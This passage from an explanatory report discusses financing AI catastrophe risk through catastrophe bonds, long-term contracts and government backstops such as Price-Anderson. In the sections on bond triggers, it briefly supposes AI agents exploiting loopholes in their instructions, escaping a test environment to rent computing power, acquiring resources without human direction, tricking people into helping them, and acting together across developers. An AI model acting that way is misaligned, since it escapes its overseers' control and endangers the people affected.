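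Reti and Weil's formula, 2% + (4 to 6) × 2%, counts the expected loss twice. The market usually defines the multiple as the whole spread divided by the expected loss, and Bodoff and Gan (2021) say practitioners use this definition to report and compare spreads. A multiple of 4 to 6 therefore gives a spread of 8% to 12%, and Reti and Weil's coupon corresponds to a multiple of 5 to 7. The table shows how much cover $50 million a year would buy at different prices, assuming a 2% expected loss.

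| Assumption | Yearly spread | Cover for $50 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reti and Weil's formula | 10–14% | $357–500 million |
| Usual formula, multiple of 4 to 6 | 8–12% | $417–625 million |
| Multiple of 11, as on early cyber bonds | 22% | $227 million |
| Multiple of 2.29, the average in mid-2026 | 4.6% | $1.1 billion |

Correcting the formula makes the plan look slightly better, but a first AI bond could easily cost as much as the first cyber bonds did. The 2% expected loss matters more than either of these, and it is Reti and Weil's own estimate rather than a model's output. If every payout used up all the collateral, 2% would mean one disaster every fifty years on average. Investors who thought 5% more realistic and asked for a multiple of 5 would want a 25% spread, and $50 million would then buy $200 million of cover.

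All of these amounts are small compared with the losses the plan is meant to cover. Anthropic's copyright settlement cost $1.5 billion. In the earlier example of disasters costing at least $1 billion, $500 million of cover would pay 4% of the average loss. Cover of $5 billion, the top of the range that Reti and Weil think the market could reach within years, would pay about 21%. They call the initial figure a floor and expect it to grow as investors gain confidence and if regulators require the cover.

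Catastrophe bonds are hard to scale much further because they are fully collateralized. A $100 billion bond would be larger than the whole catastrophe bond market, and at an 8% to 12% spread it would cost developers $8–12 billion a year.

### A coupon that moves with safety

Reti and Weil care at least as much about preventing disasters as about paying for them. They want each developer's coupon to be a base rate plus a surcharge that depends on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of the developer's safety practices. The evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute already run tests that could feed into the index. If a developer's score fell, its coupon would rise during the life of the bond rather than at the next renewal.

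Unlike an ordinary premium, the surcharge could in principle discourage disasters far larger than the collateral, because the index could measure precautions against any catastrophe, including extinction. But bondholders lose the same $500 million whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $1 trillion, so they have no reason to charge extra for the larger one. The index's designers would have to set that extra charge, and that part of the coupon would be more like a fee than a market price.

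The incentive would also be weak at the proposed size. A developer with $100 million of cover would pay $14 million a year at the top of Reti and Weil's range and $10 million at the bottom. Reti and Weil say these companies already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance, so the $4 million difference is small. A developer choosing between delaying a model by a month and paying the surcharge would pay the surcharge.

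The index would also need to detect the risk, and METR is not confident that its methods would do so at Anthropic. A developer could earn a good score for careful procedures while its models became more dangerous in ways that nobody was measuring.

### Letting developers write the trigger

AI risk bonds, a design that academics published in 2026, cover harmful behaviour by present-day systems, such as an AI agent exploiting a loophole in its instructions or a chatbot repeatedly making false statements where accuracy matters. The design excludes extinction and similar scenarios.

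They also decline to define a payout event. They argue that any fixed list of events would soon be out of date, because even developers cannot foresee every way their systems will misbehave. Each developer would write its own trigger before selling the bond, and accredited auditors would rate both the trigger and the developer's risk management. Investors would demand a higher yield for a vague or badly chosen trigger, or refuse to buy the bond.

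The designers support this with a small mathematical model. An investor can put one dollar into a safe asset that returns r, or into an AI risk bond that returns R if nothing happens and zero if the trigger is met. The investor thinks the chance of the trigger is p and dislikes risk to a degree a. In a competitive market the two choices have to be equally attractive, which gives

R = −(1/a) × ln(1 − (1 − e^(−ar)) / (1 − p))

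Suppose the safe return is 4% (r = 1.04) and a = 1. If p is 2%, R is about 1.078, so the bond pays 3.8 percentage points more than the safe asset. If p is 4%, it pays 7.9 points more. If p is above about 35%, no yield would persuade the investor to buy. In the model, p falls if the AI system does more good on average. It also falls if investors become more certain about the system's effects, provided they expect those effects to be better than the trigger level. Developers can therefore lower their costs by making systems safer or disclosing more.

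But p is also lower when the trigger is harder to meet, so the cheapest bond in the model is one that almost never pays out. A developer that wants protection would not choose such a trigger, but one that buys cover only to satisfy a regulator or reassure customers might. Investors would demand a higher yield for a vague trigger, because they would be unsure what protection they were selling, but they would accept a lower yield for a narrow one. The designers expect auditors to give a weak trigger a poor rating, but that would raise the yield only if investors took the rating to mean they were more likely to lose money, and a narrow trigger makes that less likely.

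The designers also consider why a developer would use a fully collateralized bond, which does not pool many independent risks, instead of saving the money itself. They answer that pooling works badly for rare, severe losses anyway, and that escrowed money is available to victims even when an insurer might be insolvent. The money would also be available if the developer went bankrupt.

### What would count as an AI catastrophe

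Reti and Weil list court decisions, measured events and total industry losses as possible triggers, and expect the market to show which works best. Readers of AI Frontiers thought this left out the hardest part. One asked what would happen if an AI system tricked a person into helping it, if systems from several developers acted together, or if a person released a biological weapon that an AI system had helped them obtain. Another objected that after the worst catastrophes there would be no courts and no industry to measure anything.

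A court's award of damages would establish who was responsible, but it could take many years, and most large cases end in a settlement. A bond that paid only on court-awarded damages would have paid nothing towards Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. If the bond also covered settlements, a developer could settle generously with the bond investors' money.

A bond triggered by a measured event would pay faster. Reti and Weil's example is an AI system that gains access to resources above a set amount without human direction. But the trigger has to identify disasters and little else. This one might cover a developer's agent that escaped a test environment and rented computing power for a weekend without harming anyone, yet miss a model that gave a terrorist accurate advice.

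Another proposal is a combination in which a specified technical failure moves the collateral into escrow and a court later confirms who was liable. This would protect victims if the developer went bankrupt, but they would still have to wait for the court, and investors' money would be locked up long after the bond's three-year term ended.

An industry index would avoid arguments over which company was to blame, since the bond would pay out once total AI-related losses passed a threshold. Somebody would still have to decide which losses were AI-related, and investors in a careful developer's bond would lose money when another developer's carelessness caused a disaster. Reti and Weil accept that this weakens the incentive to be safe and hope the index-linked coupon would offset this.

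The pandemic bonds paid out later than their critics thought useful, even though epidemiologists could count deaths, identify the virus and date the outbreak. Any of these designs could also pay late, because experts might disagree about what caused an AI catastrophe.

### Who would buy the bonds

Some supporters hope that a bond market would reveal how dangerous AI is by pooling what investors know. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* casts doubt on this. Developers know far more about their models than investors do, so someone would still have to test the systems before a bond sale. The paper concludes that catastrophe bonds cannot replace standards, underwriting and audits. Adverse selection could make the problem worse. If a bond is priced for a 2% yearly loss, a developer that privately estimates its own risk at 0.1% has little reason to sponsor one, while a developer that estimates 10%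 would find it a bargain.

Reti and Weil reply that selling a bond would force developers to publish risk measurements and accept outside audits. They add that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this could be a sign that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. That inference is weak, because investors might avoid even a safe developer's bonds if they could not understand the trigger or did not trust the audits.

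Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) see the lack of past losses as the central obstacle for both insurers and bond investors. They propose that the US government ask insurers each year to estimate the damage from a hypothetical AI disaster, as the Treasury already does for terrorism. The 2026 terrorism exercise combined a plane crash on data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a cloud provider. Similar estimates for AI would help governments plan, but they would show how much a disaster might cost, not how likely it was. For a $500 million bond, the likelihood is nearly all that matters, because any true catastrophe would use up the collateral.

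The hardest objection is that an AI disaster would probably coincide with a stock market crash. Hurricane bonds are attractive because their losses rarely come at such times. AI companies produced about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns between ChatGPT's launch and early 2026, so most large investors already hold a great deal of AI risk. If investors value a dollar three times as highly in a year when their shares have collapsed, a bond with a 2% chance of total loss in such a year has to pay a 6% spread before they charge anything for uncertainty or for the novelty of the contract.

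Reti and Weil acknowledge this and suggest that a fund could hold the bonds while betting against technology shares, so that a gain on the bet would offset a loss on the bonds. That could work for one fund, but whoever took the other side of the bet would lose when the shares fell and would want payment for that risk. The loss would still depend on the stock market, even if the hedge moved it to someone better able to bear it.

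### Three years at a time

Investors in a three-year bond have to assess risk further ahead than an annual insurer does. In the earlier example of a $1 billion contract whose hazard rate grows by 15% a year, a bond sold in year 1 covers about $3.5 million of expected loss, against $1 million for a one-year policy. That is only about 3% of the $102 million expected over twenty years. Each later bond would have a new price.

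A catastrophe bond's longer term makes misjudging the hazard's growth more expensive for investors. If they base the price only on the hazard at the start, and the hazard grows by 15% a year, they collect about 80% of what they need over three years, compared with 93% on a one-year policy. If the hazard doubles every four months, it is 512 times as high after three years, and they collect about 1%. Investors can charge for the growth they expect, but then the price depends on forecasts of AI progress, which differ by decades.

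For a risk this rare, the price might hardly change as the hazard rose. The lowest spread on any bond in the second quarter of 2026 was 1.95%, and some bonds with an expected loss below 1% had spreads more than 10 times that loss. At 1.95%, the developer in the example would pay $19.5 million a year for $1 billion of cover when its expected loss was $1 million. Ten years later the hazard would have quadrupled to about 0.4%, but the expected loss would still be a fifth of that spread. A modest fall in the supply of capital could change the price more than ten years of rising hazard would.

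Three-year bonds give the developer some protection from premium risk. A company that needed cover from 2027 to 2050 would face seven renewals with these bonds, compared with 23 with annual policies. At each renewal, investors who had become frightened of AI could double the price or refuse to lend. A surcharge tied to the safety index would bring back some of that risk between renewals.

Another advantage of bonds over insurance policies is that investors can trade them before they mature. If a developer released an alarming model in 2028, its bonds might fall in price the same day for everyone to see, even though the developer's base rate stayed the same. But the price would reflect only the risk during the time left on the contract. Bonds due at the end of 2029 could trade at full value even if every investor expected a disaster in 2031.

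## Contracts that run for many years

A company that sponsors a three-year catastrophe bond knows its price for three years and then pays whatever investors ask next. A household with an annual policy faces an uncertain price every year. The average home insurance premium in Florida rose from $723 at the start of 2002 to $1,465 in early 2007. According to Project Syndicate, an increase of this size is on the same order as many of the damage risks that home insurance covers. Annual policies don't insure against such increases. Economists call this reclassification risk, because the insurer moves the customer into a more expensive class.

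Much of the research on insuring against premium risk concerns health cover, because one diagnosis can make a person expensive to insure for decades.

### A payment when the premium rises

Cochrane (1995), in *Time-Consistent Health Insurance*, proposes a way to insure premium risk without long contracts. If a customer develops a long-term illness and the insurer raises the premium, the insurer also pays the customer a lump sum equal to the increase in the present value of future premiums. The customer can use the money to pay the higher premium at any company, so neither side has to stay with the other.

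Suppose a homeowner pays $1,500 a year, and there is a 2% chance that a new flood study will raise the premium to $4,500 for the next twenty years. At 4% interest, the extra $3,000 a year has a present value of about $40,800. Insuring against that increase would cost 2% of this amount, or about $815, this year, before the insurer's expenses and cost of capital.

The scheme suits illness because people fall ill at different times, so an insurer can pay the few who do from the premiums of the many who do not. But a flood study could reclassify ten thousand houses in one month, and the insurer would then owe $408 million after collecting about $8 million. Premium risk, like damage, can hit many policyholders at once. A newly released AI model that alarmed underwriters could raise the premium of every company that used AI.

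### Paying early for a guarantee

An insurer can instead promise the future price in the contract. Courts will hold the insurer to that promise, but customers can usually leave. Those whose risk falls find a cheaper policy elsewhere, and the insurer keeps only those whose risk has risen.

Jaffee and colleagues give a two-year example. The insured event would cost $100 and has a 20% chance of happening in the first year. In the second year the chance will be either 10% or 30%. Experts put the odds at 40% for the lower figure and 60% for the higher, and everyone learns which is right at the end of the first year. The table adds two contracts that customers can leave without a fee, and it omits expenses and capital.

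| Contract | Year 1 | Year 2 if the risk falls | Year 2 if the risk rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two one-year policies | $20 | $10 | $30 |
| Level price, with an $11 fee for leaving | $21 | $21 | $21 |
| Full guarantee, free to leave | $32 | $10 | $10 |
| Partial guarantee, free to leave | $25.40 | $10, from a new insurer | $21 |

Each contract costs the customer $42 on average, but customers pay more of it in the first year under the guarantees without an exit fee. Economists call this front-loading. Having paid in advance, customers have less reason to leave, and the insurer has money to keep its promise if the risk rises.

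Handel, Hendel and Whinston (2017), in *The Welfare Effects of Long-Term Health Insurance Contracts*, calculated how much front-loading a lifetime health contract would need. They used the medical claims of a large American firm's employees to estimate how health changes from year to year. Under the best contract that customers were free to leave, a healthy 25-year-old with a steady income would pay $2,750 in the first year, when their care was expected to cost $1,131. Over the first ten years, the average customer would pay $21,209 more than the cost of care.

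*Optimal Long-Term Health Insurance Contracts* (Ghili, Handel and colleagues, 2022) used claims data from Utah to compare long-term contracts with one-year policies and ideal lifetime insurance. For people whose income after medical costs stayed level, long-term contracts closed 87.7% of the welfare gap between the other two. For people whose income rose steeply, they closed only 10.8%, because these people had to pay the most when they had the least money. Starting health also mattered. Among people with a level income who entered the market at 25, the contracts closed 99.4% of the gap for those in the best health and 29.1% for those in the worst, so a long guarantee works best when people buy it before there is any bad news.

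Almost 9 million Germans have long-term health insurance contracts, which Atal, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *German Long-Term Health Insurance*, describe as the largest such market in the world. An insurer may reject an applicant or charge more for poor health at the start. After that, it cannot cancel the contract or raise the premium on the grounds that the customer has fallen ill. Atal and colleagues estimate that this simple design achieves about 96% of the welfare of the best possible contract. Customers still bear much of the risk they share, because insurers can raise premiums for a whole group if medical costs run well above the forecast and an independent trustee agrees.

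### Twenty-year cover for a house

Jaffee, Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan proposed long contracts for property in 2008, after Florida's premiums had doubled. An insurer would sell cover for five, ten or twenty years, and the policy would pass to the buyer if the house was sold. The premium could be fixed or vary within limits. Owners who cancelled early for any reason except a sale would pay a penalty.

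The proposal also addresses a problem with customers, many of whom buy disaster cover after a flood or an earthquake and drop it after a few quiet years. Florida had one million federal flood policies in force in 2000, and owners had renewed only a third of them by 2005.

Jaffee and colleagues model their proposal on the American mortgage. Before the 1930s, banks usually lent to home buyers for one to four years, with the whole sum due at the end, and routinely renewed the loan. In the Depression, depositors withdrew their money and banks stopped renewing loans. Borrowers defaulted, house prices fell and more borrowers defaulted. From 1933 the federal government replaced failing mortgages with long-term loans at fixed payments, then insured lenders against default, and private lenders adopted the same form. Jaffee and colleagues want the federal flood insurance programme to do the same for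 long-term property cover.

Maynard and Ranger think mortgages are a poor comparison for long-term property insurance. A mortgage lender's risk usually shrinks as the borrower repays, and the house secures the loan. Many mortgages also have floating rates. A property insurer's risk is more likely to grow over twenty years, and the insurer has no collateral to sell.

### The price of a ten-year promise

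Maynard and Ranger's simulation covers the easiest case, a known and unchanging hazard. They modelled a single policy with claims averaging 9 units of money a year and expenses averaging 1. Claims, expenses and investment returns varied at random. The insurer had to meet the 99.5% solvency standard in every year of the contract, using only its starting capital and premiums.

The ten-year contract needed over 50% more capital than an annual one, because its seller cannot raise the price after a bad year. Maynard and Ranger also assumed that shareholders would want a 12% return for a ten-year commitment, compared with 10% for one year. Together, the extra capital and the higher return raised the yearly premium by about 5.5%.

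The premium rises so much less than the capital because claims and expenses make up most of the price. By a rough calculation, the one-year policy needs about 7 units of capital, which adds 0.7 to a premium of 10. The ten-year policy needs over 10 units, which adds about 1.3 at the higher return.

The extra capital needed for a long contract depends on how strict the solvency test is. When Maynard and Ranger tested solvency only at the end of the contract, the extra capital levelled off at around 30%. They consider that test unrealistic because it assumes that an insurer in trouble could still borrow at normal rates. An insurer with many unrelated policies would need less extra capital than the single policy they modelled, but still more capital than it would for annual cover.

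A changing hazard adds much more to the price. Aerts and Botzen (2011), in *Climate Change Impacts on pricing Long-Term Flood Insurance*, modelled floods in all 53 dike-ring areas in the Netherlands, allowing for climate change and economic growth. According to Maynard and Ranger's summary, expected claims could be up to about 80% higher than a constant-risk estimate on a five-year contract, and up to 140% higher on a fifteen-year one. In the $1 billion example whose hazard rate grows 15% a year, an insurer that assumed a constant rate would collect $15 million over fifteen years, but expected claims would be $47.6 million, or 217% higher.

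Aerts and Botzen also found that uncertainty about the climate would always give one side a reason to prefer a short contract. If the fixed price looks too high, customers will want annual policies, and if it looks too low, insurers will. They advised the Netherlands to consider one-year flood policies until the uncertainty had narrowed.

### Rewarding prevention

The best argument for long contracts is that they can reward safety measures whose benefits come late. Suppose the company in the $1 billion example can spend $20 million on a measure that halves the hazard rate for twenty years. The measure cuts the expected loss from $102 million to about $51 million, but only $0.5 million of that saving comes in the first year.

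With annual policies, the company's premium falls by $0.5 million in year 1, and the discount grows by 15% a year. The total discount doesn't cover the measure's $20 million cost until year 14. With a twenty-year policy at a level price, the premium immediately falls from $5.1 million to $2.6 million a year, and the measure pays for itself in eight years.

A patient company with annual policies would still make the investment if it trusted insurers to keep giving the discount. At 5% interest, the twenty years of discounts are worth about $26 million today, more than the $20 million investment. At 10%, a return that many companies expect from their investments, the discounts are worth only about $14 million, so a company that requires that return would not invest.

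Maynard and Ranger think accurate annual premiums and cheap loans for safety improvements would do more good than long contracts. That works if the hazard is constant, because the premium discount is the same every year and can cover the loan repayments. It works less well if the hazard is rising. Repaying a $20 million loan over twenty years costs $1 million a year before interest, which is more than the discount in each of the first five years.

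Customers may not want contracts long enough to help. Maynard and Ranger describe a water-resistant wall plaster that costs £2,900 and saves £3,400 in a severe flood. It pays for itself in about eight and a half years where such floods come once in ten years, and in about twenty-five years where they come once in thirty. In a 2009 survey by the Association of British Insurers, 43% of respondents were interested in multi-year contracts. About 40% of those wanted three years at most, and another 40% wanted five. Nearly all of them thought the price should be no higher than for an annual policy.

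### Two guarantees that failed

Equitable Life was one of the British life insurers that underestimated the risk of guaranteeing pension rates. Between 1957 and 1988, it sold pensions that let customers convert their savings into a yearly income at a guaranteed rate. British interest rates then fell from around 15% at the start of the 1990s to 0.5% in early 2011, and age-adjusted death rates fell by 49% for men and 41% for women over about thirty years.

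When market rates fell below guaranteed rates in the 1990s, Equitable cut the final bonus of customers who claimed the guarantee. In July 2000 Britain's highest court ruled this unlawful, which added about £1.5 billion to the company's obligations. Equitable had no shareholders to absorb the loss. It closed to new customers that December and in July 2001 cut the value of its savers' pension policies by 16%, including those of people who had never had a guarantee. The government later paid up to £1.5 billion in compensation.

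American long-term care insurance pays for nursing homes and help at home. Customers typically buy it decades before they need it and expect to pay a level premium. Insurers had assumed that about 5% of customers would drop their policies each year, but the true figure was nearer 1%. Leaving deaths aside, 36% of customers remain after twenty years at 5% and 82% at 1%, so more than twice as many people can claim. Handel and colleagues cite research that found the customers who left were healthier than those who stayed. Falling interest rates also reduced what insurers earned on saved premiums.

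In 2017 a court ordered the liquidation of Penn Treaty, an insurer with about 76,000 long-term care customers. The next year General Electric, which had stopped taking on new long-term care business in 2006, announced a $6.2 billion charge and said it would add $15 billion to its reserves over seven years. Other insurers used a clause that let them raise premiums for a whole class of customers with regulators' approval. In 2016 the long-term care program for federal employees raised its premiums by an average of 83%. Customers who had paid for years to avoid the risk of rising premiums still faced it, at an age when few other insurers would take them.

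Both products failed because of changes that affected nearly all customers at once. Selling more policies made the losses larger, whereas in ordinary insurance it makes losses more predictable.

### Premiums that follow an index

An adjustable contract guarantees that cover will be available but lets the price change with the risk. Jaffee and colleagues suggest linking the premium to a public index that neither side can manipulate and capping the yearly increase, as adjustable-rate mortgages do. If the premium on the $1 billion contract could rise by at most 10% a year while the hazard grew by 15% a year, the insurer would collect about $57 million over twenty years, a little over half of what it needed. A higher cap would protect the insurer but expose the customer to larger premium increases.

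Someone also has to choose the index that sets the price. In 2006 the modelling firm RMS asked a Florida state commission to certify a hurricane model that reflected the recent rise in storm activity. The commission refused, and certified the model only after RMS based it on average activity since 1900. Maynard and Ranger report that Aerts and Botzen doubted an index could separate a trend in flood risk from chance and natural climate cycles. Maynard and Ranger add that customers facing a variable price would probably need a right to cancel, which would undo the long-term relationship.

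A public insurer could offer longer contracts than a private one. It can raise money from taxpayers after a disaster, so it needs less capital at the start, and it has no competitors to take its best customers. But political pressure tends to keep public premiums low. In 2017 Congress cancelled $16 billion that the federal flood insurance programme owed the Treasury, and the programme still sells one-year policies.

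Private multi-year contracts for businesses and wealthy households usually run for no more than three years, though longer commercial contracts are common in a few European countries. European courts have historically enforced such contracts for up to five years. The European Commission has worried that long contracts keep new insurers out of the market.

French construction is an exception. Since 1978 the law has required builders to insure against serious defects for ten years after a building is finished. Insurers can offer this cover because they have seen many buildings age, and the chance that a wall cracks does not change much from one decade to the next.

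### A ten-year price for AI

AI has neither of these advantages, and the capital costs of insuring it would be far higher than in Maynard and Ranger's simulation. Suppose a contract pays $1 billion once if an AI disaster happens within ten years, and the hazard rate stays at 0.1% a year. An insurer with only this contract needs no capital to be 99.5% sure of surviving one year. Over ten years the chance of a payout is about 1%, so the same standard requires nearly the whole $1 billion from the first day. At a 12% return, that capital costs about $120 million a year, against an expected annual loss of $1 million. A large reinsurer with many unrelated risks would need much less capital, but most of its own reinsurance contracts would run for only a year or two.

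Uncertainty about the hazard would raise the price further. Jaffee and colleagues report a 2007 survey in which 78 actuaries and underwriters priced cover against a $100,000 loss. Some were given an agreed probability of 1%, some a range from 0.5% to 2%, and some the conflicting estimates of two experts, one confident in 0.5% and the other in 2%.

| Information about the probability | One-year contract | Twenty-year contract, per year |
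|---|---|---|
| Agreed at 1% | $1,521 | $1,589 |
| Somewhere from 0.5% to 2% | $1,913 | $2,246 |
| Experts disagree: 0.5% or 2% | $1,894 | $2,133 |

Jaffee and colleagues attribute the higher prices to aversion to ambiguity, but there is a simpler explanation for the one-year contracts. The average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, which alone justifies a price 25% higher than an agreed probability of 1% would. The twenty-year contracts cost 34% to 41% more than with an agreed probability, so their prices appear to include some extra caution. Uncertainty about AI would probably raise prices further, since the survey's two estimates differed only fourfold, while forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive differ by over twenty years.

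Competition could push the price the other way. Suppose the hazard for the $1 billion contract, with the limit renewed each year, either stays at 0.1% for ten years or jumps to 1% from the third year. Expected claims over the ten years are $10 million in the slow case and $82 million in the fast one. An insurer that thinks the two equally likely must charge $4.6 million a year before the cost of capital, while one that gives the fast case a 10% chance can charge $1.7 million and win the customer. If the hazard does jump, a seller of annual policies can raise its price in the third year, but the ten-year insurer is held to its original price and collects about $17 million against expected claims of $82 million.

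Front-loading also suits the buyers poorly. A young AI company that expects its revenue to multiply resembles the people with steeply rising incomes in Handel and colleagues' study, for whom paying early was a burden. The company may also doubt that it will exist in ten years, as may its insurer.

A contract with a fixed price would also have to specify which systems it covers. If a developer's premium stayed the same for ten years whatever it built, it could train a far more dangerous system without paying more for insurance. Insurers could instead copy French construction insurance and charge once for each model, at release, to cover ten years of harm from that model. The developer would then face the cost of later harm while it could still decide not to release the model. This would matter most for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot withdraw them. A single model's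 abilities are also easier to test than those of all future systems, though users keep finding new ways to extend those abilities. The insurer would still need capital for all ten years on the day of release.

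## Compulsory cover, industry pools and government backstops

Developers are unlikely to buy ten-year cover for each new model by choice, and insurers are unlikely to offer it. Governments can require companies to insure, let insurers or competitors share losses in a pool, and act as a backstop by promising to pay losses that private cover cannot.

### What a mandate can change

Suppose a developer with $1 billion of assets has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $50 billion disaster. A $2 billion liability policy would cost at least $20 million a year, but the developer would gain nothing from it, because it would still owe its victims $48 billion and go bankrupt. A developer that considers only its own losses therefore won't buy the policy at any price. A law requiring the policy would make the developer pay for part of the risk it creates, and its victims would get $2 billion more if the disaster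 happened.

Compulsory cover also stops careful companies from dropping out and leaving the insurer with the careless ones. An insurer that covers every developer can compare their incidents and expect to have the same customers next year. This gives it a reason to pay for safety research, which an insurer with competitors may avoid because the competitors' customers would soon benefit too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites research showing that insurers with a monopoly spend more on preventing losses.

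But requiring insurance does not help insurers estimate the size of the hazard, and it does not by itself lengthen the contract. Most countries make drivers buy liability insurance, and insurers still reprice it every year. A mandate also achieves little where liability is weak, because a liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on California's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that compulsory insurance will not track the risk if courts do not hold developers responsible for harm.

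### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

The oldest American example of compulsory cover with a backstop comes from nuclear power. In the 1950s electricity companies hesitated to build reactors because one accident could ruin them. Insurers had never offered any other American industry more than $15 million of liability cover, but they formed a pool and offered $60 million. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of public money per accident and capped the industry's liability at the total, $560 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives this history in a 2021 report to Congress.

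In 1975 Congress began to replace the public money with the industry's own. It required owners to promise up to $5 million for each large reactor if any such reactor had an accident. By November 1982 these promises covered 80 reactors and came to $400 million. With the $160 million of cover that the insurers' pool was selling, they reached the $560 million cap, so the government's share fell to almost nothing. The table gives the current amounts from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

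| Layer | Who pays | Amount for one accident | When they pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers' pool | $500 million | Owners pay premiums every year |
| Shared assessment | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | $15.0 billion, or $15.8 billion with a 5% surcharge | Only after an accident, at up to $24.7 million a year per reactor |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No set amount or source of money | After the accident |

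Collecting the full assessment at $24.7 million a year would take nearly seven years. Owners have never had to pay it. The largest claims so far followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, for which the insurers' pool paid about $71 million. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, cover was available to families by the time Pennsylvania's governor recommended evacuation, but the last lawsuit did not end until 2003.

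Unlike annual insurance, the shared assessment gives reactor owners a reason to consider long-term risks. Each owner could lose up to $166 million per reactor if a competitor has an accident, whether this year or in twenty years. Closing a reactor does not always end the obligation, and the 95 reactors subject to it include a Californian unit that no longer operates.

Critics object that the cap spares owners the full cost of the worst accidents. Damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster has exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculated that the limit for a similar American accident at three reactors would be $47.8 billion. The law also charges every large reactor the same assessment, however well its owner runs it. In *Preparing for the Improbable*, Dubin and Rothwell modelled owners' decisions about safety equipment and found that assessments based on each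 reactor's risk would produce more safety than equal ones.

### A pool that saves between accidents

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a group that had 23 member insurers in 2019, provides the private layer. Each member bears a fixed share of every loss. The group has sold nuclear liability cover since the 1950s, under different names. A policy stays in force until the owner or ANI cancels it, even while engineers dismantle the reactor, but the owner pays a new premium each year.

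About 75% of each premium goes into a reserve that ANI can use only for claims and the cost of handling them. After ten years it returns part of the money, and the amount depends on the whole industry's claims. In 2018 it returned $53 million, or 92% of what its customers had paid into the reserve in 2008. From 1957 to 2008 it returned 62% overall. The insurers keep the investment income, which provides about half of their earnings from this business.

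Customers paid $640 million into the reserve between 2009 and 2017. If smaller claims had used little of it, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) could have paid a full $450 million claim, the limit in 2018, from money it already held. After a larger loss, it would rebuild the reserve from later premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes this as paying past losses partly out of future premiums and future losses partly out of past premiums. An insurer with ordinary annual customers cannot count on doing this, because they may leave when it raises the price. ANI can, because reactor owners must keep buying cover and it is the only seller.

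As a result, nuclear cover has been much steadier than other liability insurance. ANI kept selling cover through the liability crisis of the mid-1980s, and in 2003 it raised its limit from $200 million to $300 million, even though several members had withdrawn after September 11, 2001. But despite more than sixty years of good results, the amount insurers will risk on one accident has not grown in real terms. The 1957 limit of $60 million was worth about $546 million in 2019 dollars, and ANI's limit in 2019 was $450 million.

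Premiums vary with the reactor's type, size, location, containment and operating record. ANI's engineers inspect the plants and can add a surcharge, and according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, their ratings correlate with the regulator's reports and with the industry's confidential safety index. But the average premium for a site with one reactor was only about $1.1 million in 2025. A large reactor sells several hundred million dollars of electricity a year, so a 20% surcharge would be more a warning to the plant's managers than a serious cost.

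### One accident in 400 reactor-years

ANI has almost no large claims to learn from, so its underwriters set prices mainly by judgment. *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, a 1981 study for the regulator by Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, used the premiums to work out the underwriters' implied estimate of about one serious accident in 400 reactor-years, where "serious" meant damage to the reactor core. The official figure, from the government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, was one in 20,000. For a fleet of 70 reactors, the insurers' rate meant an accident about every six years, and the official rate meant one about every 290 years.

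The regulator's staff later used actual reactor incidents to check accident probabilities. In *Changes in Probability of Core Damage Accidents* (1992), they estimated the chance that each incident could have gone on to damage the core, then added up these chances for each year. Trout concludes from this work, in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, that the insurers' figure had been the more accurate one.

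Counting meltdowns is less decisive, because Three Mile Island is the only one at a large American commercial reactor in more than 4,000 reactor-years, a rate between the two estimates. Owners also made reactors safer after 1979, so the later years are weak evidence about the reactors that insurers were pricing in 1981.

Premiums are a rough guide to how likely insurers think an accident is. The current annual premium of $1.1 million is 0.22% of the $500 million limit. If premiums paid only for claims, and every accident used up the limit, that would imply one accident in about 450 years. But ANI returned 47% of the total premiums from 1957 to 2008, and subtracting a similar share lowers the implied rate to one in about 850 years. Some of the remaining money pays for capital, inspections and brokers, so treating the whole premium as expected claims would make insurers look more pessimistic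 than they are.

The nuclear insurers were much more cautious than the official engineers and seem to have been right. The 1992 check relied on a record of near misses, which reactor owners have to report to the regulator. No comparable record exists for AI, so a regulator in 2040 might not be able to tell whether 2027 premiums were too low.

### The terrorism backstop

The American terrorism insurance programme, created after the attacks of 2001, keeps cover available without setting a long-term price. Commercial insurers must offer terrorism cover. After a large enough attack, each insurer pays claims up to 20% of its yearly premiums in the affected lines of business. The Treasury pays 80% of the rest, until losses reach $100 billion. The Treasury charges nothing in advance but can recover some of the money later through a surcharge on policyholders.

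An insurer with $500 million of such premiums pays the first $100 million of its claims. If an attack leads to $1.1 billion of claims, the insurer pays $300 million in total and the Treasury pays $800 million. Past the first $100 million, each extra $100 million of claims costs the insurer only $20 million, so it has less reason to spread its customers across districts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls the programme a straight subsidy and cites evidence that it has led to moral hazard.

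Congress created the programme in 2002 for three years and has renewed it several times. The 2019 renewal runs until December 31, 2027. An expiry date lets Congress end a subsidy that the market no longer needs, but it also exposes the whole market to premium risk on the same day. Even nuclear cover depends on the programme. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expected that without it, ANI would replace the separate limits on its policies with one shared limit for all its customers, as it did after the 2001 attacks.

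The government charged reactor owners for its nuclear backstop, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that the backstop has made a modest profit. The fee was a fixed amount per unit of a plant's maximum power, so, as Trout points out, an owner could lower it only by building a smaller reactor. The nuclear backstop cost taxpayers less than the terrorism programme, but it did no more to reward care.

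### A narrow mandate and a mutual insurer

Several proposals adapt these schemes to AI. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout first describes a mandate that he thinks would fail. It would require many AI developers and users to buy cover for all kinds of harm, with limits of about $100 million. Insurers would exclude catastrophes or give them little attention, and would rely on claims to correct their prices. The largest companies would insure themselves through their captives.

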